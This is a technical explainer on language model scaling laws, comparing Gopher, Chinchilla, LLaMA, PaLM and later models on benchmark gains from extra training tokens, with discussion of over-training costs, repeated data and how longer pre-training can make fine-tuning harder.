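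Chinchilla's lower scores than Gopher on crash blossom (ambiguous headlines) and mathematical induction are also weak evidence of a lost skill, since all the models score near 50% on both. Dark humor detection provides stronger evidence, because Gopher was well ahead of the smaller models there and Chinchilla scored 17 points below Gopher.

### Did anything go from chance to competence?

No MMLU subject jumped from chance with Gopher to high accuracy with Chinchilla. Gopher was at chance in abstract algebra (25.0%) and high-school mathematics (23.7%), and Chinchilla scored only 31.0% and 31.9%. On most of the BIG-bench tasks where Chinchilla made large gains, Gopher already scored clearly above the smaller models, so the improvement started before Chinchilla.

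Metaphor boolean is the clearest exception. The model has to judge whether one sentence correctly restates a metaphor in another, which is a yes-or-no question. Gopher scored 59.3%, below the 61.3% of the smallest model in its family, which has 44 million parameters. Accuracy had not improved across six models spanning a more than 6,000-fold range in size, but Chinchilla scored 93.1%. Logical sequence is a weaker example. Gopher seems to have answered only one more of the 33 questions correctly than the smallest model, while Chinchilla scored 64.1%. On analogical similarity, Chinchilla scored clearly above chance but was still far from competent.

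Performance had risen above chance on far more tasks within the Gopher family, where Rae and colleagues trained every model on 300 billion tokens and varied only model size and some training settings.

| | 417 million | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| RACE, high school (%) | 27.2 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
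| Natural Questions (%) | 3.4 | 8.1 | 16.5 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 8.6 | 18.8 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 64.6 |

Scores on MMLU and RACE stay near 25%, the score expected from guessing, up to 7.1 billion parameters and are far above it at 280 billion. Gopher, the largest model, is 39 times the size of the next model down, a gap of more than five doublings, so RACE scores could have risen by a steady 8 points per doubling. With no measurements in between, the increase appears as a jump, which is one reason these models later appeared in claims of emergence. Scores on the two closed-book tests, which have no floor set by guessing, rise with every increase in model size.

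Extra tokens didn't cause whatever happened in that gap. By the time Chinchilla appeared, few tasks remained on which a model of this class could still improve from chance to competent performance.

### Why two models cannot show a curve

DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion. The difference in their scores therefore combines the effect of more tokens, which should help, with the effect of fewer parameters, which should hurt. To separate the two effects, one would also want a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion, but DeepMind trained neither.

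The comparison therefore probably understates the value of the extra tokens. The scaling formula from the previous section predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which is worse than Gopher's 1.99. Such a model would probably have scored lower than Gopher on benchmarks too, so the gain from it to Chinchilla would have been larger than 7.6 points on MMLU. The size of that gain is unknown because nobody trained the smaller model on 300 billion tokens.

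Even that model would add only a second point to the curve. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model still scored about 59% on metaphor boolean after 300 billion tokens. The rest of Chinchilla's training is 2.2 doublings, so a steady gain of 15 points per doubling would end at 93%. So would a score that stayed flat until one trillion tokens and then jumped. Benchmark results from Chinchilla's checkpoints could distinguish the two, but Hoffmann and colleagues report results only for the finished model. They name the lack of tests at intermediate scales as a limitation. They also trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, so there is no second seed for estimating how much of a task's score is due to chance.

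### What else changed

Chinchilla also differs from Gopher in ways that have nothing to do with the amount of text:

- **Optimizer.** DeepMind replaced Adam, the rule that turns each batch's errors into parameter adjustments, with a variant called AdamW. In trials with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower final loss.
- **Numerical precision.** Gopher's parameters were in a 16-bit format with random rounding. Rae and colleagues later found that this hurt training. For Chinchilla, DeepMind kept a 32-bit copy.
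- **Tokenizer.** About 94% of the tokens are the same. The new tokenizer no longer converts special characters to standard forms, which Hoffmann and colleagues found particularly helpful for mathematics and chemistry.
- **Data proportions.** Books went from 27% to 30% of the mix and code from 3% to 4%, while the main web collection went from 48% to 45% and Wikipedia from 2% to 1%.
- **Batch size and learning rate.** Chinchilla used batches half as large and a peak learning rate 2.5 times as high.

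The changes to the optimizer and numerical precision both favour Chinchilla. In a trial with 680 million parameters, the Chinchilla setup clearly beat the Gopher setup, so some of the gain would have appeared without any extra text. The trials measured only loss at small scale, so they don't show how many benchmark points came from these changes. In the trials, AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the learning-rate schedule, so the choice of optimizer can produce a late improvement that looks like a benefit of more tokens.

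Another problem is leakage, where test questions appear in the training text and a model can score well by remembering them. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the extra data may have inflated Chinchilla's results on tests of text prediction. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they consider leakage less of a concern. Their view is fairly well supported for BIG-bench, because people wrote or selected its questions by hand and it has safeguards against web scraping. The support is weaker for MMLU, because its questions come from real exams and DeepMind didn't filter them out of the corpus, which it had assembled before adopting the benchmark.

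Judging by the data proportions, Gopher trained on roughly 28% of the main web collection, while Chinchilla went through all of it about 1.24 times. An exam page in that collection would almost certainly have been in Chinchilla's training text but probably not in Gopher's. A large gain in a single subject therefore needs to be checked for leakage before anyone calls it a new ability. The difference in coverage doesn't show that leakage raised the MMLU score, and a gain spread over 51 subjects looks more like general improvement.

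### The forecasts that Chinchilla beat

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to estimate the best MMLU score that any model would have reached by certain dates. At the time, GPT-3 had scored 43.9% and the best system 48.9%. The average forecast from 73 forecasters was 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, already above the June 2022 forecast. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, 4.2 points above the June 2023 forecast and 15 months ahead of it.

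In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt recalls that the first year's results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. He and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

Such a surprise doesn't show that scores jumped, because the forecasts were tied to dates. To get one right, a forecaster had to guess how much compute developers would spend, how they would split it between parameters and tokens, and when they would publish, as well as how scores respond to training. In September 2021, the standard advice was still to put most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind instead trained a smaller model on more tokens and got better results with about the same compute. A forecast extrapolated from the older approach would have been too low even if MMLU scores rise smoothly with tokens.

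An average over 57 subjects can also hide jumps. If the score in one subject suddenly went from 30% to 70%, the MMLU average would rise by only 0.7 points, too little for forecasters to notice. Forecasters erred by misjudging the overall pace of progress, and they can get better at judging it even if the curves don't change. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports that the median forecast for a later set of five benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate.

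## LLaMA's training past the Chinchilla point

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta therefore looked for the best model that could be run with a given amount of compute. They trained four models, the smallest on about seven times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. They also published curves of the loss and six benchmark scores during training, whereas Gopher and Chinchilla give only final scores.

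### Why train a small model for longer

A model performs about 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so halving the parameters roughly halves the running cost. A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on enough extra tokens. The developer then pays more to train the model once but less each time it is used.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the compute involved. The smallest LLaMA model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula predicts a loss of 2.087 for this model. A model with about 15.4 billion parameters, trained on 305 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with the least training compute. Training the smaller model takes 43% more compute (4.0 × 10²² operations against 2.8 × 10²²), but running it takes 56% less. The extra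 training takes 1.2 × 10²² operations and each token in use saves 17 billion operations, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after about 700 billion tokens, or 700,000 tokens for each of a million users.

Small models also need less hardware. LLaMA-13B runs on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

### How far past the ratio each model went

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
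|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

Meta trained only the smaller LLaMA models far past 20 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-65B nearly matches Chinchilla in size and token count, so its results provide no evidence about over-training. Meta later went much further past that ratio with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

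All four models trained on the same mix of text. About 82% of it came from the web, and the rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The models went through most of this text about once. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to 10% of its peak.

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B were trained on the same number of tokens with the same learning rate, so comparing them shows the effect of size. The same is true of LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B. No two LLaMA models have the same size but different token totals, so any evidence about the effect of tokens has to come from each model's curves over the course of training.

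### What the training curves show

One figure in the paper plots loss against training tokens for all four models, and another plots scores on six question-answering and common sense benchmarks during training. On most of the six, Touvron and colleagues found that scores improved steadily and in line with the model's perplexity on the training text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls whenever the loss does.

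The LLaMA paper names two exceptions to the steady improvement it found on most benchmarks, SIQA and Winogrande, but neither shows a sudden jump. Scores on SIQA varied a lot during training, which the paper says may mean the benchmark is unreliable. The finished models score between 48.9% and 52.3% on it, so a fluctuation of two or three points is nearly as large as the whole difference between the smallest and largest model. On Winogrande, LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B had similar scores throughout training, even though the larger model had a lower loss.

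Meta's LLaMA training curves are weaker evidence against jumps than they look. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspect that Meta applied exponential smoothing to the curves, because the early points for LLaMA-65B don't fit the pattern of the other models. This smoothing blends each measurement with the ones before it, so it would turn a sharp step into a slope.

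Touvron and colleagues also report that the 7B model was still improving "even after 1T tokens", the point at which its training ended. As in any run with a cosine schedule, the falling learning rate probably exaggerates the slope at the end of the curve.

### The Chinchilla formula for a 7B model

Touvron and colleagues contrast their 7B result with the Chinchilla recommendation of about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. The result does not disprove the Chinchilla law, because the formula behind the recommendation predicts that a small model will keep improving well past that point.

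For 6.7 billion parameters, the published constants give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(6.7 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 = 1.875 + 410.7/D^0.28

The size term is 0.185 and stays the same throughout the run. Only the data term changes:

| | Data term, 200 billion tokens | Data term, 1 trillion tokens | Loss, 200 billion tokens | Loss, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 0.281 | 0.179 | 2.157 | 2.055 |
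| Refit | 0.153 | 0.085 | 2.155 | 2.087 |

Training on five times as many tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.07 to 0.10. Under both sets of constants, LLaMA-7B also has a lower predicted loss than a 10-billion-parameter model trained on the recommended 205 billion tokens, whose predicted loss is 2.13. Training LLaMA-7B takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the larger model.

The formula also shows that training past the Chinchilla point uses compute inefficiently. Under the refit, 1% more parameters would have lowered LLaMA-7B's final loss about twice as much as 1% more tokens. LLaMA's steady gains are therefore what the Chinchilla law predicts when a developer chooses to over-train.

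These figures do not estimate LLaMA's actual losses, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to runs on DeepMind's own text and tokenizer, and the loss per token depends on both. LLaMA's tokenizer, for example, splits every number into single digits. Judging by the values that Du and colleagues read off the published curves, LLaMA-65B had reached a loss of about 1.8 after the first tenth of its run. The formula gives about 2.08 for that point, and the refit puts even a perfect predictor's loss at 1.82. Only the general pattern of shrinking but continuing gains applies to LLaMA.

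### The tasks the curves leave out

The main gap in the LLaMA evidence is that Touvron and colleagues did not track performance during training on the tasks where researchers most often claim sudden gains. They report scores on MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems and coding tests only for the finished models.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
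| GSM8K (%) | 11.0 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 50.9 |
| HumanEval (%) | 10.5 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |

The GSM8K score doubles from LLaMA-13B to LLaMA-33B. LLaMA-33B has 2.5 times the parameters and was trained on 40% more tokens, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

Comparisons with other developers' models have the same problem. The next table compares LLaMA-13B with GPT-3, which has 13 times as many parameters, and LLaMA-65B with Chinchilla. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

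| Benchmark (%) | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | Chinchilla | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 39.9 |
| TriviaQA (filtered), 64 examples | – | 64.0 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 63.4 |

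LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute. It trained on 1 trillion tokens and GPT-3 on only 300 billion, but the extra tokens alone probably don't explain the lead. If both models had trained on the same kind of text, the Chinchilla formula would give LLaMA-13B a slightly higher loss than GPT-3 (2.02 against 2.00 with the published constants, 2.05 against 2.01 with the refit). Du and colleagues also credit better data filtering, and LLaMA's network differs from GPT-3's in a few ways, such as how it represents the position of each token.

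Comparing LLaMA-65B with Chinchilla helps show how much the training text matters, because their sizes are within 7% of each other and both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA-65B scores higher on every benchmark in the table except MMLU, where it trails by 4 points. It leads by 8 points on TriviaQA. (The paper's text also lists BoolQ as an exception, but its table shows LLaMA-65B ahead there.)

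Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA did worse on MMLU because it trained on few books and academic papers. They used 177 gigabytes of such text, while DeepMind and Google used up to 2 terabytes of books. They add that Gopher's larger quantity of books may also explain why it beats GPT-3 on MMLU but is comparable to it on other benchmarks. The proportions of training data fit this explanation, since books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training text (about 63 billion tokens) and 30% of Chinchilla's (about 420 billion). Nobody has tested the idea by retraining LLaMA with more books. Two models with nearly the same size and token total can still differ by several points in either direction, so a gap of that size between different developers' models is poor evidence about the effect of training on more tokens.

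### One model trained for longer: PaLM-62B

The LLaMA paper's tables also include a better test of extra tokens, from Google. Google first trained PaLM-62B, which has 62 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. It then continued training the model to 1.3 trillion tokens, according to Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. This raised the ratio from 13 to 21 tokens per parameter. The last column below shows the much larger PaLM-540B, also after 780 billion tokens. MBPP is a second coding test.

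| Benchmark (%) | PaLM-62B, 780 billion tokens | PaLM-62B, 1.3 trillion tokens | PaLM-540B, 780 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.1 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| HumanEval | 15.9 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| MBPP | 21.4 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| BoolQ | 84.8 | 83.9 | 88.0 |
| PIQA | 80.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.7 | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| Winogrande | 77.0 | 77.0 | 81.1 |

(Another table in the LLaMA paper gives 53.7% for the first MMLU score, which would make the gain 9.1 points instead of 7.7.)

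The gains are large on exams and code and close to zero on common-sense benchmarks. On HumanEval, the longer run solved about 39 of the 164 problems, compared with 26 for the shorter run. On MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, the extra tokens closed between half and three quarters of the gap to PaLM-540B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts that the extra tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.02, so a small change in loss can accompany a large gain on some benchmarks and almost none on others.

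Wei and colleagues also tested versions of both models that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On eleven classification tasks, the average score rose from 74.3% to 77.3% when the prompt included instructions and meaningful labels. It changed by less than 1 point in the three harder settings, which left out the instructions, the labels or both.

This comparison is also complicated because the continued run used repeated data, as Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) note in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. They describe the resulting gains as small and weaker than those from fresh text. That description fits the common sense scores but not the MMLU and code scores. If fresh text would have helped more, the table understates the value of extra tokens. The result also depends on how Google set the learning rate for the continuation.

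None of the seven scores started at chance, and two measurements of each cannot tell a steady climb from a jump.

### Replications that tracked MMLU, mathematics and code

Other groups have since trained similar models and tested them on the missing tasks during training. In *The Fine Line*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) retrained two open models of LLaMA-7B's size, OpenLLaMA and Amber, on different mixes of text. Both models follow the design of Llama 2, which is close to LLaMA's.

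| Training tokens (billions) | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA (%) | 27.5 | 25.6 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 43.2 | – |
| MMLU, Amber (%) | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 35.3 | 42.0 |
| GSM8K, OpenLLaMA (%) | 2.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 10.8 | – |
| GSM8K, Amber (%) | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval, OpenLLaMA (%) | 11.6 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 19.5 | – |
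| HumanEval, Amber (%) | 7.9 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 18.9 |

GSM8K and HumanEval scores climb slowly and unevenly, while MMLU scores rise after a clear delay. OpenLLaMA stayed near chance on MMLU for its first 400 billion tokens, three times the Chinchilla recommendation for its size, and then rose by about 18 points. The checkpoints are 50 billion tokens apart, and the largest gain between consecutive checkpoints was 3.9 points, about a fifth of the total. Amber's scores show the same pattern, but they began to climb some 200 billion tokens later.

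LLaMA-7B finished at 35.1% on MMLU, below both replications. Its MMLU score, too, may well have risen above chance only late in the run, while its scores on the benchmarks Meta plotted improved steadily.

CommonsenseQA, a five-option test where guessing scores 20%, comes closer to showing a jump. OpenLLaMA scored between 19% and 22% for the first 500 billion tokens, then 24% at 550 billion, 36% at 600 billion, 44% at 650 billion and 56% at the end. With checkpoints only at 500 and 700 billion tokens, the rise from 22% to 45% between them would have been well over half of the total and would have counted as a jump.

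The learning rate schedule, as well as the number of tokens, may have contributed to these late rises. They began around the middle of each run or somewhat later, and a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate fastest at the midpoint. Separate runs with different token totals could show whether the point at which the rises start moves with the schedule.

The scoring method may also matter. In Yang and colleagues' results, Amber improved earlier on one benchmark and OpenLLaMA on another. On CommonsenseQA, Amber scored 37% after 8 billion tokens, while OpenLLaMA was still at chance after 400 billion. On the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, OpenLLaMA scored 54% after 50 billion tokens, while Amber stayed below 31% until 900 billion.

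One model's delay on common sense and the other's on science more likely came from different answer formats in the two evaluations than from differences in the training text, which could hardly cause delays of hundreds of billions of tokens. A researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each option, or only to the letters A, B, C and so on. A model may give the correct text the highest probability on many questions long before it learns to pick the matching letter.

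The original Amber run supports this explanation. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained Amber with LLaMA-7B's exact architecture and nearly the same settings, and tested 360 checkpoints about 3.5 billion tokens apart. ARC scores rose throughout the original run, while Yang and colleagues' run on the same text stayed near chance on both halves of ARC for most of training. But MMLU scores rose late in both runs, after an early dip in the original.

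## Models trained on many times the Chinchilla token count

Touvron and colleagues stopped training LLaMA-7B at 149 tokens per parameter, while it was still improving. Developers now train some small models on thousands of tokens per parameter, a hundred or more times the Chinchilla ratio. A rare ability has plenty of time to appear in runs this long, but most developers publish only final scores.

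### Published token counts, 2023 to 2026

Most of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which split much of their network into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number that process a given token, called active parameters, determines how much compute that token takes. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter is active.

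| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 2023 | 7 | 7 | 2.0 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 70 | 70 | 2.0 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 2024 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
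| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 153 | 1,636 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 713 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 2026 | 975 | 41 | 45 | 46 | 1,098 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 32 | 20 | 653 |

The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, so it doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters if total parameters are counted, but at 33 times that ratio if only active ones are. The clear cases of over-training are therefore small dense models such as Llama 3 8B.

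### Did Llama 3 keep improving at the same rate?

When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that the 8B and 70B models had continued to improve log-linearly on up to 15 trillion tokens. Taken literally, this means that each doubling of the tokens improved performance by the same amount. Meta did not say which measure of performance it meant, and it published neither the curves nor the checkpoints behind the statement, so nobody outside the company can check it directly.

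The Chinchilla formula predicts that each doubling of the training tokens lowers the loss by less than the doubling before it. The next table shows the predicted fall in loss for each of the last four doublings before 15 trillion tokens. These predictions are the same for a model of any size.

| Training tokens (trillions) | 0.94 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 3.75 | 3.75 to 7.5 | 7.5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
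| Published constants | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Refit | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The last doubling brings about half the gain of the first. On a noisy benchmark, a curve that bends this slowly would be hard to tell from a straight line. Meta's statement is plausible if it means that the models never stopped improving, but it doesn't rule out jumps in individual skills.

An independent experiment found gains that shrank much faster. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters in separate runs of 10 to 320 billion tokens, each with a full learning-rate decay. Average accuracy on six common sense and science benchmarks rose steadily at first. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, or 3 points per doubling, but the next doubling added less than 1 point. Qi and colleagues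 estimate that gains level off at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, far below Llama 3 8B's 1,875. However, their benchmarks are fairly simple, and all the pre-training text came from one filtered web collection.

Models may keep improving on harder tasks for longer. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report from two research institutes in Zhongguancun, describes a dense model with 7.4 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens. Across 54 checkpoints, most of the gains on general benchmarks came within the first 2.5 trillion tokens, while scores on code and harder mathematics were still rising after that. The learning rate stayed constant during this phase, so it cannot explain the late gains. A change in the training data could explain them, because the developers increased the share of code and mathematics after the first trillion tokens.

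One result in EvoLM does look like a jump. Qi and colleagues trained their models further on mathematical text and then on worked problems, and tested them on two sets of maths questions.

| Pre-training tokens | 80 billion | 160 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, 1 billion parameters (%) | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Maths accuracy, 4 billion parameters (%) | 11.3 | 22.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model's score nearly doubled when its pre-training tokens doubled from 80 billion to 160 billion, a ratio of only 20 to 40 tokens per parameter. Since the later training was the same, the extra pre-training is the obvious cause. But after 80 billion tokens this model did slightly worse than the smaller one, which is odd. If that run was a poor one, the jump is partly an artefact, and repeating the run with a second seed would help check this. With only two token totals, it is also impossible to tell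 where between them the score rose.

### What over-training costs and saves

Developers accept these small gains because a small model is cheaper to run. By the earlier estimate, these savings offset LLaMA-7B's extra training after the model had processed about 700 billion tokens in use. A model trained for as long as Llama 3 8B has to process far more to offset its extra training.

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with Llama 3 8B's size and token count. Reaching the same loss with the least training compute would take about 34 billion parameters and 645 billion tokens. The table compares the two models.

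| | 8 billion parameters | 34 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 645 billion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Compute to serve 1 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | 6.8 × 10²² |
| Total after serving 1 trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Total after serving 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

Training the small model takes 5.5 times as much compute as training the large one, but the two break even after serving about 11 trillion tokens. At 50 trillion tokens, or 137 billion a day for a year, the small model uses less than half as much compute in total. For a research model that serves only 1 trillion tokens, over-training would waste compute.

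For a model that serves 50 trillion tokens, the formula puts the least total compute at around 10 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, rather than 15 trillion, which would save a further 11%. Meta had other reasons to prefer a smaller model, since it gives the weights away and many users' computers have little memory. These figures are rough because none of the runs behind the formula used more than 500 billion tokens, and the example extrapolates to 30 times that.

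### Repeated data

Developers who train on 30 or 40 trillion tokens may run out of good text and have to repeat some of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For a fixed compute budget, training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as using new text throughout. With more repetition, the benefit of further training eventually fell to zero.

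They extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7U tokens of new text, sixteen passes are worth 10.6U, and no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16U. Each repeat helps a little less than the one before, so the formula has no point at which repetition suddenly stops helping. Like the Chinchilla formula, though, it describes only the average loss and is smooth by construction.

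Later studies suggest that the limit on repetition depends on what a developer repeats and how. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models could be trained on a small set of specialised text up to 32 times late in training before they began to overfit, or fit the repeated text at the expense of new text. That is far more than four passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus.

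*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) explores how to use a limited amount of web text when compute is plentiful. One method is to train an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that make predictions together. The best ensemble beat the best single model trained without extra regularisation by 9% on average across three benchmarks. In a test of continued pre-training, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method with all 73 billion. With differences this large, a token count that includes repeats is of little use unless the developer also reports the number of passes and the training method.

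### When longer pre-training makes the final model worse

Nearly every released model is fine-tuned, meaning it is trained further on a smaller dataset, such as example conversations. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extra pre-training can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

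"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports an experiment on checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned three times on a dataset of conversations, with the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it fell back to the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on images with text also led to declines on some benchmarks, but not on the image task itself.

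The decline in OLMo-1B began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the start of the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at around 17.5 trillion tokens, close to what developers now use.

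The checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters in separate runs of 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then either fine-tuned the models or added random noise to their parameters, and measured the loss on the kind of text used in pre-training. The same amount of noise did more harm to models trained on more tokens, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, the harm disappeared on some tasks but remained on others, including maths and code.

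Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for this damage:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, also called sharpness. The higher the curvature, the more a given move raises the loss. Longer pre-training lowers the loss before fine-tuning but seems to increase the curvature. At first the lower starting loss matters more, so the fine-tuned model improves. Later the starting loss hardly drops, and the extra damage from higher curvature outweighs that small gain, so the fine-tuned model gets worse.

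Springer and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one by one, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. When noise of variance γ² is added, learning the feature changes the loss by at least (2dγ² − σ)σ, where d is the width of the network. Once σ is less than 2dγ², each new feature therefore raises the loss measured after the noise. The proof shows that the effect is possible in principle, but it can't be used to predict when a language model would reach that point.

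In EvoLM, where every run had a complete learning-rate schedule, Qi and colleagues found partial support for the idea that longer pre-training can harm fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. When they doubled pre-training from 160 to 320 billion tokens, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell from 55.3% to 54.4%, and accuracy by majority vote fell from 25.6% to 24.8%. But accuracy with a single answer rose from 23.8% to 25.3%. These changes are small and go in both directions, so they are better evidence for a plateau than for harm.

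### Replies to the finding

Researchers who replied accept that later checkpoints can be more fragile, but attribute much of this to the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness in checkpoints of five models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness increased as the learning rate fell. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, had a constant learning rate for most of training, and their sharpness stayed flat until the cooldown. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate also caused less forgetting, even among models that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. Rofin and colleagues call the link between the pre-training schedule and sharpness correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

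Their account doesn't easily explain the results of the small controlled runs. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of them, yet the longer runs were more fragile. However, a longer run with a cosine schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so we can't fully separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more time at low learning rates.

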